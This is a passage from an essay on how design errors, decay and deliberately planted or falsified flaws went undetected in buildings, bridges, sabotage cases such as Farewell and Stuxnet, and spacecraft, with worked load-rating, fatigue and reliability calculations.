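Duthinh also points out that a current American standard applies only 75% of each wind load when wind acts along both axes at once. This is weaker support than it seems, since two loads at 75% still add up to 150% in a brace that carries both. The instant-by-instant calculations are better evidence, but Park and colleagues had no complete set of the tower's drawings and chose their own member sizes. Their wind data also came from an isolated building in open country, whereas Citicorp Center had tall neighbours. Duthinh partly answers the objection about neighbours by noting that the original wind-tunnel tests included the surrounding buildings and also found larger overturning forces in face winds.

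According to NIST's *Blown Away*, a tower safely designed for face winds would also have been safe in diagonal winds, whether its braces were welded or bolted. But the design team had left out the safety factor for the bolts, and NIST did not test whether the actual bolts could withstand a face wind. Diagonal winds were therefore probably less dangerous than LeMessurier believed, but the joints may still have been too weak. Greenburg found LeMessurier's own review of the errors among his papers at Harvard, so engineers may still be able to check whether they were.

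### Interstate 35W, Minneapolis, 2007

Citicorp's engineers had the chance to repair their error, but the Interstate 35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis had been in use for 40 years when its main span fell at about 6:05 p.m. on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The bridge was a truss, a frame of steel members joined in triangles, with steel sheets called gusset plates connecting the members at each joint. American City & County's *NTSB says design flaw contributed to Minneapolis bridge collapse* reports that the plates at eight of the 112 joints were half as thick as a margin of safety required.

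NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) traces the collapse to the plates at the U10 joints. Renovations in 1977 and 1998 had thickened the deck and added new barriers, which helped raise the dead load by 19.5%. On the day of the collapse, contractors preparing to resurface two lanes had placed about 578,735 pounds of sand, gravel, vehicles and equipment on the centre span, nearly five times the weight of the traffic in the span's open lanes. The sand and gravel had been roughly over the U10 joints since about 2:30 p.m.

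It took little bad luck for these loads to coincide, because the extra deck weight was always present and busy traffic came every working day. Only the pile of materials was rare. The contractor had also stored materials on the truss without harm for a pour on 23 July, but those were near its north end, so they provided no evidence about the U10 joints.

The original designer, Sverdrup & Parcel, had no procedure to ensure proper calculations for the main gusset plates. The NTSB also blamed state and federal officials for not reviewing the design adequately. Jacobs Engineering bought the firm's successor in 1999, years before anyone asked who was liable.

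Later engineers had further chances to find the error when they calculated the bridge's load rating, the live load it could safely carry. They used the formula

$$RF = \frac{C - A_1 D}{A_2 L},$$

where *C* is the capacity of a member, *D* and *L* are the effects of the dead load and of a standard truck, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are safety factors. A result above 1 means that the member is strong enough. The weakest member determines the rating of the whole bridge.

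The rating factor is very sensitive to added weight when a part has little spare capacity. As an illustration, suppose the dead load is 70 and the live load is 30, with safety factors already included. A part with a capacity of 200 has a rating factor of 4.3, and a part with half that capacity has a factor of 1. If the dead load then rises by 19.5%, the factors fall to 3.9 and 0.54. A new deck that any sound bridge could carry may therefore be dangerous for one with a hidden weakness.

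Minnesota's transportation department rated the bridge in 1979 and 1995, and it passed both times. The 1995 rating covered only the approach spans, and federal researchers later found no surviving load rating of the truss. Even a full rating would have left out the gusset plates, because the national manual gave a method for rating members but not their connections, and the department's software could not model the plates. Engineers generally believed that the rules for gusset design were so cautious that a plate was always stronger than the members it joined. This was reasonable for a plate designed by those rules, but in Minneapolis it meant that reviewers relied on a calculation nobody had confirmed.

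After the collapse, the NTSB asked the state to rate the bridge under its increased dead load and the weight of the construction materials on it. Every member the analysts checked passed, because they had again left out the gusset plates. In January 2008, ten months before its final report, the NTSB called for states to check the stress in gusset plates before modifying similar bridges, as ENR's *In I-35W Bridge Probe, NTSB Official Pushed for Early Recommendation on Gussets* describes.

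### Champlain Towers South, 2021

A structure can fail without a rare load if it starts with so little margin that slow decay can use it up. Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, had stood since 1981 when it partly collapsed in the early hours of 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. After examining two dozen possible scenarios, NIST (2026) concluded that the failure most likely began beside the swimming pool, in a concrete deck that rested directly on the columns of an underground garage.

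The deck failed by punching shear. As a slab bends over a column, diagonal cracks open in the concrete around the column head. If a crack becomes too wide to transfer the load, the connection loses most of its strength, and the slab can slide down as though the column had punched through it.

A design firm that NIST hired found many places where the deck did not meet the code in force when the building was designed. In some, it had less than half the required strength. The code itself also had limitations. The builders then made the deck weaker still:

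- They placed the upper steel bars about 2 inches below the surface instead of ¾ inch. In a slab designed with these bars 8 inches above its underside, for example, this would reduce the effective depth by about 16%, and the bending strength by a similar amount.
- They spaced the bars near the columns 20% to 40% wider than the drawings showed.
- They ran too few bars over the columns. At one column, the investigators found two in each direction instead of four.

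NIST could find no record of whether the designer had approved these changes or an inspector had noticed them.

The owners later added weight to the deck, including large planters that were not on the drawings and, during repairs in 1996 and 1997, a layer of sand and paving. Meanwhile, salty water corroded the steel. NIST found no sudden load in June 2021 that could explain the timing. It thinks corrosion was most likely the final factor, although it recovered few bars from the most critical connections. It also calculated that vibration from pile driving at a neighbouring site, which residents had felt, was too weak to damage the deck.

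Design and construction errors still account for most of the missing safety margin. If the deck had been built to code, the same corrosion might have led only to another repair.

Two connections broke about two weeks apart. The slab sagged an inch or two but did not fall, and its load shifted to the neighbouring columns, which were also too weak. NIST reconstructed the last three weeks from photographs and interviews.

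| Time before the tower fell | What people saw or heard |
|---|---|
| About three weeks | A long crack in a planter wall; a gate jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch |
| About one week | The gate jammed again after a drop of about an inch; water ran down all sides of a nearby garage column |
| 17 to 11 hours | A gap between a planter and the deck |
| 9 hours | A leak through a crack in the garage ceiling, which later poured like a tap |
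| 8 to 9 minutes | Crackling sounds |
| 6 minutes | The street-level parking deck had fallen |
| 4 to 5 minutes | The pool deck collapsed towards the tower |

A more robust joint between deck and tower might have limited the disaster to the garage. As the deck tore away, it damaged two joints beneath the tower's columns. The floor concrete in these joints was weaker than the column concrete, and most of the joint region had no steel ties around the columns' main bars. NIST built two full-size copies of the joint, loaded each with 650,000 pounds and broke off the deck. The joint lost strength, its steel buckled and the column began to drop.

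NIST has not yet published its final report or its recommendations.

### What an inspector could have seen

Since inspectors take the drawings as given, only a new calculation can show whether the design was adequate.

| Structure | What routine inspection could have shown | What only recalculation could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Citicorp Center | Almost nothing, since wallboard hid the joints; an inspector who removed it would have found sound bolts | Whether there were enough bolts, and for which winds |
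| Interstate 35W | Corrosion, cracks and bowed gusset plates | That the undamaged plates were about half as thick as they should have been |
| Champlain Towers South | Leaks, rust, unplanned planters and, in the last three weeks, movement of the deck | That parts of the design had less than half the strength the code required |

The bowed plates in Minneapolis were the best visual clue to a design error. A plate may bow because it is close to buckling, and an engineer who asked why might have calculated its strength. But the NTSB found that officials generally paid little attention to such distortion. Inspections and a university study had examined the bridge's known fatigue cracks, which played no part in the collapse.

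Anyone who used the gate at Surfside in June could see the signs, but few people could have known what they meant. *NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse* (2026), a post on the American Society of Civil Engineers' forum, says that recognising the significance of such signals takes technical expertise. A structural engineer called to look at the jammed gate might have linked it to the cracked planter and closed the deck. A routine inspection a year earlier would have found only leaks and rust, which are common in seaside garages.

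Recalculating a structure's strength can miss a defect or misjudge its severity. Recalculation revealed Citicorp's weak joints, although it may have exaggerated the danger from diagonal winds. Engineers in Minneapolis missed the weak plates because their calculations didn't include them. At Champlain Towers South, an engineer working from the drawings would have found that the design was too weak but would still have overestimated the strength of the deck as built. Calculating the deck's actual strength required measuring where the builders had put the steel.

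## Flaws planted or concealed on purpose, 1981–2026

None of the investigations described so far found that anyone had wanted the structure to fail. In a few other cases, people planted a flaw or falsified the records that would have exposed one. A saboteur wants the part to fail, but an employee who falsifies a test result may hope that it holds.

### The Farewell affair

In the 1970s, a section of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a large programme to obtain Western technology. Its collecting arm was called Line X. In 1981 Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who assessed what Line X brought in, passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. The documents, which France shared with the United States, included a list of the technology the Soviets still wanted.

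Gus Weiss, who worked on the staff of the US National Security Council, recounts in *The Farewell Dossier* that he proposed a plan to the director of the CIA in January 1982. The United States would supply altered versions of items on the list, which would "appear genuine but would later fail". A latent defect planted this way has to pass the recipient's checks and then fail in use. Line X obtained its goods covertly, so Soviet engineers could hardly ask the maker for drawings or test records.

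Weiss argued that the plan would succeed even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. He reports that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

According to Weiss, the Soviets never detected the programme. Thomas Reed, who served on the same staff, wrote in a memoir that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology. Neither man cites Soviet records, which could settle the point. A KGB veteran later said the service had thoroughly checked its secret purchases. If its engineers had quietly thrown out some of the altered goods, the CIA might never have learned of it.

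### The disputed pipeline explosion

Reed's 2004 memoir added the claim that the altered goods included control software for a Siberian gas pipeline, and that in the summer of 1982 the software caused an explosion visible from space. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reports that the CIA had approved publishing these details. Reed wrote that the US military feared a missile launch until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

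The evidence for this story is thin. Weiss's account, published eight years earlier, mentions the flawed turbines but not pipeline software or an explosion. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, retold the story in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) but acknowledged that it had found no primary source for it. It also dated the blast to around Halloween instead of the summer.

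Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the likely region in 1982, remembered only one gas explosion there that year, in April. By his account in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, a government commission found that workers had left out a bend that would have protected the pipe during sharp temperature changes, and the weights that should have held it down in marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the bog and expanded. At night it shrank and snapped, and the fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away.

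Pchelintsev had a motive to deny that the CIA had fooled his service, although his version reflects badly on Soviet builders. The dates also support his account if the April fire is the one Reed meant. That fire came only about three months after Weiss made his proposal, which left little time to alter the software, let the KGB steal it, and wait for it to be installed and fail.

A review in *Inside Story* of Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the pipeline attack. Technology experts also thought it almost impossible to hide such a flaw in the simple software of 1982. *Story of Gus Weiss* (Schneier, 2020) leaves open whether there was any explosion. On this evidence, the CIA probably did not blow up a pipeline.

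A metallurgist examining the broken pipe might have been able to tell whether it burst under high pressure or snapped as it cooled. But if high pressure was the cause, the metallurgist could not have told from the fracture whether the control software contained an ordinary bug or a planted one.

### Operation Merlin, 2000

In February 2000 a Russian nuclear engineer nicknamed Merlin, who was working for the CIA, took plans for a nuclear weapon component to an Iranian diplomatic mission in Vienna. AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports that the plans were incomplete and contained dozens of hidden errors, meant to make Iran waste years of work. Nobody answered the door, so he left the plans in a mailbox under a newspaper. The Iranians never contacted him. He testified that he and senior CIA staff considered the mission a success, but the Iranians would have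 been equally likely to stay silent if they had found the errors or never opened the envelope.

The journalist James Risen revealed the operation in his 2006 book *State of War*. According to a description relayed in GBH's *Jeffrey Sterling, Former CIA Officer, Is Convicted of Espionage* (2015), Risen argued in the book that the mission was reckless and may have helped Iran's nuclear programme. A recipient who found and corrected the errors would have had useful plans.

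The well-known claim that the courier himself noticed a flaw comes from Risen's book. emptywheel's *CIA Doesn't Want You to Know It Gave Iran Nuclear Blueprints* (2011) quotes a passage in which the Russian sees within minutes that something is wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2008) cites another of Risen's claims, that the Russian told the Iranians there was a flaw. In 2015 the courier testified at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, the former CIA officer accused of leaking the operation to Risen, and called parts of the book completely untrue, including passages about him having second thoughts. AP's report of the testimony does not mention him noticing any errors, so the claim that he did still rests on the book.

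A test arranged by the American side is better evidence that specialists could overcome the errors. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling, Merlin Meets Curveball* reports that a red team, a group assigned to play the adversary, was able to use the plans within five months. Preparing the first offer had taken three and a half years. The foundation sympathised with Sterling, but the result is plausible because engineers who distrust a design can recalculate it, as LeMessurier did with the joints of Citicorp Center.

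### Stuxnet, discovered in 2010

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Unlike the flaws in the Farewell goods, it was introduced into a plant that was already running. Centrifuges spin very fast and break easily, and Iran's were an old design with a poor record. Stuxnet made them fail more often while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the extra failures looked like the usual breakdowns.

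In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus firm in Belarus, found Stuxnet while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, and analysts at the American security firm Symantec then worked out what kind of equipment it attacked. Symantec later traced an early version to 2007 or earlier. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally acknowledged responsibility.

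As far as is publicly known, engineers at Natanz had not identified the cause before the outside analysts did. The engineers had the broken machines, but a centrifuge can break from overstress without sabotage. The analysts had the program and could tell from its instructions what it was designed to do.

### False certificates for rocket parts

NASA lost two climate satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, in almost identical accidents on Taurus XL rockets. Both times the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during the climb, failed to split open and fall away, leaving the rocket too heavy to reach orbit. Frangible joints, aluminium parts that a small explosive charge breaks on command, held the fairing's halves together.

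The investigators had no wreckage to examine. After the first loss they named four possible causes, and engineers changed the system and added a pressure sensor. According to NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release*, readings from that sensor helped the second board rule out two of the four causes. The board concluded that one side rail had not fully broken near the nose, but found no root cause. It thought a rubber part inside the joint might have slumped under acceleration and vibration. It also noted that the joint's qualification tests had mostly used sub-scale samples and had not always covered every flight condition.

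The board therefore saw a possible design defect that testing under the wrong conditions had missed. In April 2019 NASA instead blamed faulty aluminium from Sapa Profiles, Inc. (SPI), an Oregon firm that had falsified its test results, and put the loss at more than $700 million. NASA's director of launch services said the agency cannot retest every component and pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. Evaluation of this metal's strength went no further than SPI's own laboratory.

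SPI's parent company admitted the falsification in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019). From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager and his staff altered failing results by hand. From about 2002 to 2015, Dennis Balius, who became supervisor of the main testing laboratory, led a second scheme on the firm's computers. The two groups altered more than 6,100 results in total. They avoided the cost of scrapping metal and collected bonuses that depended partly on production. The firm made a profit of about $1.8 million on the affected orders.

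Employees discovered the fraud well before the government did. Shortly before 2006, the plant manager told a colleague to keep an auditor, Balius, away from a filing cabinet. Balius was already altering results himself. The colleague became curious, looked inside and found years of altered forms. The colleague later told a quality-assurance manager, who replied that new software would soon make the handwritten changes impossible. In July 2014 a technician wrote to the main plant manager that tests were faked daily. The plant manager passed the complaint to the same quality-assurance manager, and the faking continued.

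NASA's inspector general had subpoenaed the firm's records in April 2013. SPI first supplied black-and-white scans, which did not clearly show the changes. When the investigators asked for the original forms in 2014, SPI's lawyers noticed figures in a different colour of ink. The plant manager was colour-blind. Balius did not mention the computer scheme when the lawyers interviewed him. The lawyers and the firm's quality department discovered it only in the summer of 2015. He had kept running it during the investigation.

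It is less certain that the metal caused the two losses. The Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* states that SPI disputes NASA's conclusion and that nobody has determined liability. SPI admitted to fraud, but not to causing the losses. The joint had to break in a predictable way, so inconsistent metal is a plausible reason for it to fail twice. The slumped rubber part is also a plausible cause, and the two could have acted together. NASA also had some reason to prefer a supplier's fraud as the explanation over gaps in the joint's testing.

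The agreement describes an order from March 2007 for which SPI's certificate listed passing results. NASA's tests showed that the extrusions NASA received were too weak. The weak metal proves that the certificate was wrong, but not that someone at SPI altered the results. Whether someone did is still unknown because nobody could recover the original computer data.

SPI pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and the court imposed three years' probation and $34.1 million in restitution, according to the Department of Justice. Balius went to prison for three years. Both convictions were for deceiving customers, and no prosecutor alleged that anyone at SPI wanted a rocket to fail.

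### The Shaanxi bridge, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a highway bridge in China's Shaanxi province collapsed after flash floods, leaving 62 people dead or missing. In June 2026, China's State Council Work Safety Commission published findings on how builders and inspectors had handled the project. Zhang reports for the Chinese news service ECNS that the firm supervising construction approved departures from the design, kept inaccurate logs and signed off on inspections although the bridge did not match its plans.

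A separate firm was responsible for testing. One of its project managers found that the foundation did not match the design, then altered the data and records. The firm later issued its inspection reports without correcting them.

Most defects in the earlier chapters passed because the test could not reveal them. In Shaanxi, the inspection revealed the discrepancy, and an inspector knew about it before the bridge was accepted. More testing would not have helped unless someone independent of the project had received the results. No one can tell from the altered records whether a foundation built to the plans would have survived the flood.

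### How the flaws came to light

| Case | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell goods | 4 years to the first press report, 14 to Weiss's account | Participants and journalists made it public; no confirmed discovery by Soviet engineers | Documentary: participants' accounts |
| Merlin plans | 6 years | A journalist | Documentary: leaked information, later sworn testimony |
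| Stuxnet | About 3 years after the earliest known version | Outside software analysts | The program's code |
| SPI certificates | About 18 years for the handwritten changes, 13 for the computer scheme | SPI's lawyers and quality staff, during NASA's investigation; some employees knew earlier | Documentary: original forms and computer records |
| Shaanxi bridge | Findings published almost 2 years after the collapse | State investigators; a project manager at the testing firm knew earlier | Documentary: records that did not match the foundation |

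No broken part in these cases proved intent by itself. Stuxnet comes closest to an exception because its code both caused the damage and recorded what its creators intended, but the proof still came from the code rather than the centrifuges.

Broken parts can sometimes prove sabotage. A cable sawn halfway through keeps tooth marks that no ordinary load would leave. A design flaw leaves no comparable trace, so the investigator depends on records and testimony. A pattern of errors may also help. Dozens of mistakes in a set of plans that all obstruct the same function are more suspicious than a single mistake, though how suspicious depends on how often honest designers make such mistakes.

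Missing records are much weaker evidence than altered ones. The committee investigating the Bay Bridge rods could not find many of the contract's quality records, but nobody concluded that the supplier had planted a flaw. If SPI had thrown away its old forms, investigators might have found weak metal and wrong certificates but no evidence of who had changed the numbers.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

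A deliberate flaw enters the public record only if someone discovers or discloses it. Suppose there are 100 careless schemes and 100 careful ones, and investigators uncover 80% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Of the 85 schemes they uncover, 94% will be careless, although half of all schemes were careful. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that people who hide flaws usually make obvious mistakes.

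The record offers some support for this. The handwritten scheme at SPI was discovered partly because the man in charge could not distinguish ink colours. Stuxnet drew attention because a customer's computers kept restarting. According to the National Security Archive, Reed said that the officials who discussed how to use the Farewell documents kept no written memoranda. Without the participants' later accounts, there might be little to find.

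Nobody can tell from these cases how many others remain hidden. Five known cases would imply ten in total if half come to light, but a hundred if only one in 20 does, and there is no independent way to measure that share. Weiss complained that officials in the 1970s had treated a lack of evidence for Soviet technology theft as proof that there was none, and Vetrov's documents later showed that Weiss was right. But the same argument would support a belief in any number of undiscovered flaws, whether or not they existed.

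The sample may also be biased in the other direction, by including sabotage that did not happen. Intelligence services and their former officials may benefit from claiming a success, and a rival who believes the claim may start to distrust sound equipment. Reed wrote that the whole operation was intended to make the Soviets suspect everything. The famous pipeline sabotage probably did not happen.

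Balius's scheme lasted about 13 years, even though he supervised more than 20 technicians during his years at the laboratory and at least one of them complained in writing. A designer who planted a flaw alone should be harder to discover, because he would have no accomplices to inform on him and might never need to falsify a record.

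## Spacecraft that passed their tests and failed later, 1998–2026

Investigators could compare SPI's certificates with metal that NASA had received from the firm. But when a satellite fails in orbit, investigators rarely get the broken part back and have to work from telemetry, test records and any spares still on the ground. Their first explanation is sometimes wrong. The satellite has usually passed tests that were, in at least some respects, harsher than the conditions in which it failed.

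### What a thermal-vacuum test can find

A satellite in low orbit passes through sunlight and the Earth's shadow about 16 times a day. It has no air around it, so its electronics can lose heat only by conduction into the structure and by radiation. To imitate these conditions, engineers put the satellite in a chamber, pump out the air and chill the walls, usually with liquid nitrogen, while lamps or heaters warm the satellite. They hold it at its hot extreme for some hours and run its equipment, then do the same at the cold extreme, and repeat the cycle a few times.

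Equipment that stayed cool on the bench only because air carried its heat away can overheat in the vacuum of a thermal-vacuum test. The temperature swings strain every joint between materials that expand by different amounts, so a badly soldered joint may open. Running the equipment for a long time also helps reveal defects. During a thermal-vacuum test for MMS, a group of four NASA science satellites, a transistor failed from corrosion after hundreds of hours. A misdirected laser had burned a hole in its case, solvent had got inside, and an earlier leak test had missed the hole. Jesse Leitner, who was Goddard's chief engineer for safety and mission assurance, describes the case in *A structure for lessons learned capture with several lessons from EEE parts*.

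A fault like this is already close to failure, so a few cycles or a few hundred hours of testing may expose it. A well-made joint with too short a fatigue life will pass because the damage has hardly begun.

### Ten test cycles and 29,200 orbits

Suppose that solder attaches a ceramic component to a circuit board. The board expands more than the ceramic, and the solder has to absorb the difference. The shear strain in the outermost joint, meaning its sideways movement divided by its height, is roughly

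$$\Delta\gamma = \frac{L\,\Delta\alpha\,\Delta T}{h},$$

where *L* is the distance from the middle of the component to the joint, Δα is the difference in expansion per degree, Δ*T* is the temperature range and *h* is the height of the solder. If *L* is 5 mm, Δα is ten millionths per degree, Δ*T* is 40 °C and *h* is 0.1 mm, the strain is 2%. Solder is soft, so much of this strain is permanent until the next half of the cycle forces the metal back.

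In the 1950s the American engineers L. F. Coffin and S. S. Manson independently found that a metal's life under such cycles falls as a power of the permanent strain in each one. For solder, engineers often take the power as 2. If the permanent strain is proportional to the temperature range, then

$$N = A\,(\Delta T)^{-2},$$

where *N* is the number of cycles to failure and *A* is a constant for the joint. Basquin's stress–life line applies mainly to parts that spring back after each load, whereas the Coffin–Manson relation applies to parts that yield in every cycle.

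At 16 orbits a day, a spacecraft in low orbit goes through about 29,200 thermal cycles in five years. If each of these spans 40 °C and each test cycle spans 100 °C, a test cycle does (100/40)², or 6.25, times as much damage, so the test needs about 4,700 cycles to match the mission. The shortened acceptance programme that Welch and McCarthy allow for electronic units with good heritage has as few as 10 cycles, which at 100 °C each would use up as much fatigue life as about four days in orbit.

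A large satellite warms and cools slowly. At eight hours a cycle, 4,700 cycles would take more than four years, nearly as long as the mission. Engineers instead life-test the design by cycling sample boards in small, fast chambers, preferably long before launch.

The result also depends heavily on the exponent in the formula. With an exponent of 3 instead of 2, about 1,900 test cycles would be enough. An engineer who assumes 3 when the true value is 2 will stop the test after the equivalent of two years in orbit and believe it has covered five.

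The simple formula also leaves out time. Solder creeps, meaning it slowly deforms under a steady load, so a joint that spends half an hour at each temperature extreme may suffer more damage than one in a chamber that changes temperature quickly. If the test's temperature range is very wide, the board may soften or the joint may break in a way it never would in orbit.

### When satellites fail

Castet and Saleh (2009), in *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability*, drew on failure data for 1,584 Earth-orbiting satellites launched between January 1990 and October 2008. Such data are incomplete, because many satellites were still working when the study ended and others had retired in good health. A simple count of failures would treat a satellite launched last month as though it had already proved itself for 15 years. Researchers in this group instead use the Kaplan–Meier estimator,

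$$\hat R(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{m_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of satellites still under observation just before failure time $t_i$, and $m_i$ is the number that fail then. If one of 100 satellites fails, the estimate falls to 0.99. If 49 healthy ones then leave the sample and one of the remaining 50 fails, the estimate becomes 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. The simple count would give 0.98.

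Hiriart, Castet and colleagues (2009), in *Comparative Reliability of GEO, LEO, and MEO Satellites*, used this method to compare orbits. Of 882 satellites in low orbit, 70 had retired because of a failure. Their reliability fell to about 97% within one year and 95% within six years. Of 495 satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, 22 had failed. Their reliability was 98.7% after one year, 97.5% after six years and 92.5% after twelve.

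A single Weibull curve cannot follow both an early drop and a late one, so Hiriart and colleagues combined two:

$$R(t) = \alpha\,e^{-(t/\theta_1)^{\beta_1}} + (1-\alpha)\,e^{-(t/\theta_2)^{\beta_2}}.$$

The best fit for geosynchronous satellites puts about 5% of them in a group with a shape parameter of 4.1 and a scale parameter of 9.8 years. A satellite in this group has about one chance in 12,000 of failing in its first year, but a 90% chance of failing by its twelfth. If such a group exists, testing all its satellites for a year would probably expose none of them. However, the fit uses two groups mainly to match the curve, and 22 failures are too few to show that the groups correspond to different kinds of satellite.

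Dubos, Castet and Saleh found in *Statistical Reliability Analysis of Satellites by Mass Category* (2009) that small satellites fail early more often, while the reliability of large ones drops sharply after about seven years.

| Mass at launch | Satellites | Reliability after six months | Reliability after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 kg | 415 | 96.8% | 91% |
| 500 to 2,500 kg | 554 | 98.7% | 94% |
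| Over 2,500 kg | 475 | 98.3% | 87% |

Dubos and colleagues excluded the Iridium satellites, a constellation that began telephone service in 1998, from their statistical analysis. These satellites weighed 657 kg each and shared one design, and a great many failed, mostly from a malfunction in the attitude and orbit control system. Excluding them was reasonable because the statistical method assumes that failures are independent. But a design defect would be expected to cause the same fault across a fleet, so without Iridium the average for medium-sized satellites is a poor guide to the risk of such defects.

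*Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020* (Grile, Bettinger and Schubert Kabban, 2025) found that satellites launched between 2011 and 2020 were less reliable than those launched in either of the two previous decades. Early or failed re-entries were a particular problem in 2011–2020, so part of the decline may have little to do with equipment wearing out.

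### What engineers find in system tests

Satellite makers usually find many faults before launch. Weigel and Warmkessel (2001), in *Understanding the Enterprise Value of Test*, examined 23,124 discrepancies on 224 spacecraft from 1973 to 1999, or about 103 per spacecraft. A discrepancy is any departure from the requirements, and they counted those that engineers recorded between joining the payload to the rest of the spacecraft and shipping it from the factory.

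Engineers found nearly two-thirds of these discrepancies under ordinary room conditions. Most of the rest appeared in thermal vacuum tests, which accounted for 33% of discrepancies on communications satellites and 15% on others. Thermal cycling outside the vacuum test accounted for about 3%, and the acoustic, vibration, acceleration and shock tests together for less than 3%. These shares are a poor guide to each test's value, because finding one loose part in a vibration test may save a mission, while a faulty test cable may produce several harmless entries.

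Mistakes by employees and operators caused 27% of the discrepancies, design problems 25% and test equipment 17%. System tests therefore expose design errors as well as poor workmanship, but these are errors that cause trouble within the days or weeks of the test. The tests are unlikely to reveal a joint that will fail after 20,000 orbits.

Engineers do not always follow up on what they find. In nearly a quarter of cases, they prescribed no long-term corrective action, the most common outcome. They may also accept a strange result because it is within limits. In ground tests, the heat pipes for the main imager on GOES-17, an American weather satellite launched in March 2018, performed differently from others of their kind. The project team tried to understand why. It accepted the pipes because they met the specification, and it did not record them as a risk. In orbit, they failed to cool the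 imager properly, according to Leitner's *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005*.

### ICESat's lasers and an old battery

Some damage depends more on time and temperature than on the number of cycles. NASA launched ICESat in January 2003 with three lasers for measuring the height of ice sheets. The first laser failed after little more than a month of operation. A review board traced the probable cause to the diodes that powered it. Indium solder had come into contact with thin gold wires and reacted with them to form a brittle compound, which weakened the wires until they broke.

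Gold and indium can react even at room temperature, so the wires may have been losing strength while the laser was still on the ground and working normally. The other two lasers used the same kind of diodes, so the spares gave less protection than they seemed to. NASA then ran the lasers for about a month at a time, a few times a year, and kept the mission going until 2009.

Engineers often estimate how heat speeds up such a reaction with the Arrhenius relation,

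$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E/k_BT},$$

where *T* is the absolute temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is an energy barrier that depends on the reaction. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, for example, a part at 60 °C ages about 28 times as fast as one at 20 °C, so a month in an oven represents more than two years. But indium melts at about 157 °C, and well before that the metals may behave differently.

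The American weather satellite DMSP-F13 broke up in February 2015, after almost 20 years in orbit, and scattered dozens of pieces of debris. The US Air Force traced the fault to the wiring of the satellite's battery charger. Steady pressure had probably worn through the insulation over many years and exposed the wires, causing a short circuit that overcharged the battery until it burst.

A charged battery in orbit can endanger other satellites long after its own mission is over. To protect them, DMSP-F13's wiring had to remain safe for as long as the battery stayed connected. The satellite had long outlived its planned service, so the failure could fairly be called ordinary ageing if its only purpose was to collect weather data.

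### Capacitors that met their specification

About 10 months after the launch of Landsat 8, an Earth-observing satellite, engineers noticed an abnormal current in the electronics of its thermal infrared instrument, which then began to grow exponentially. They suspected that a conducting filament had formed inside a circuit board but could not confirm it. They switched to the backup electronics, and a similar current appeared there about five months later.

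Goddard engineers then switched on spare boards from storage, and one soon began to leak current in the same way. After it had run for weeks, they used a thermal camera to trace the heat to two ceramic capacitors. X-rays showed no cracks, but acoustic microscopy, which uses reflected sound to locate internal gaps, showed that layers inside had separated. About half of the unused capacitors from the same batch had such gaps. Leitner notes that the gaps alone are not an established cause of failure. He proposes that weak ceramic cracked inside the part, and silver then migrated through the crack and connected the electrodes.

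The capacitors met the highest grade of the relevant military specification. Testers had checked them as loose parts, but the flaw caused trouble only after installation. Leitner attributes failures or serious anomalies on six spacecraft, including the loss of two commercial satellites in 2018, to this one manufacturing problem.

Engineers had already seen an example on the ground in 2007, when they found a leaking capacitor while testing an instrument for NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory. They cut it open and found a separated layer running from one terminal to the other. They replaced that part but left the rest of the batch in place. In May 2014 a capacitor in the same instrument failed in orbit, and the project recorded it as a random failure. Goddard's engineers connected the cases only during the Landsat inquiry, when one of them remembered a conversation about the earlier fault.

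Responsibility is hard to assign. According to Leitner, the manufacturer knew about the problem, but its parts met the specification, and it believed they failed only when soldered by hand, which it advised against. Builders of the affected instruments had soldered them by hand. The people who wrote the specification had not included a test that could detect the flaw. Each group could point to a decision by another, although nobody appears to have intended a failure.

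### SAC-D, and a test that probably caused the damage

The Argentine satellite SAC-D carried Aquarius, a NASA instrument that measured the saltiness of the sea. It launched in June 2011 on a three-year mission. Its power system used commercial converters, which change one direct-current voltage into another. The first converter failed about a year after launch, and others followed. The design could tolerate several failures, so the satellite completed its three years. About a year later, the remaining converters failed and ended its extended mission.

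Investigators first blamed poor workmanship, a natural explanation for a commercial part from a maker Goddard had little experience with. Before launch, technicians had cut open sample converters as a quality check, and some had features that violated the military standard.

Years later, Goddard's engineers reviewed the records again and concluded that the irregularities broke the rules but did not credibly explain several failures spread over one to four years. They also compared the test levels with the manufacturer's data sheet, which the first investigators had not done. The converters had a limit of 500 g of steady acceleration, but testers had subjected every one that flew to 3,000 g, and all had passed.

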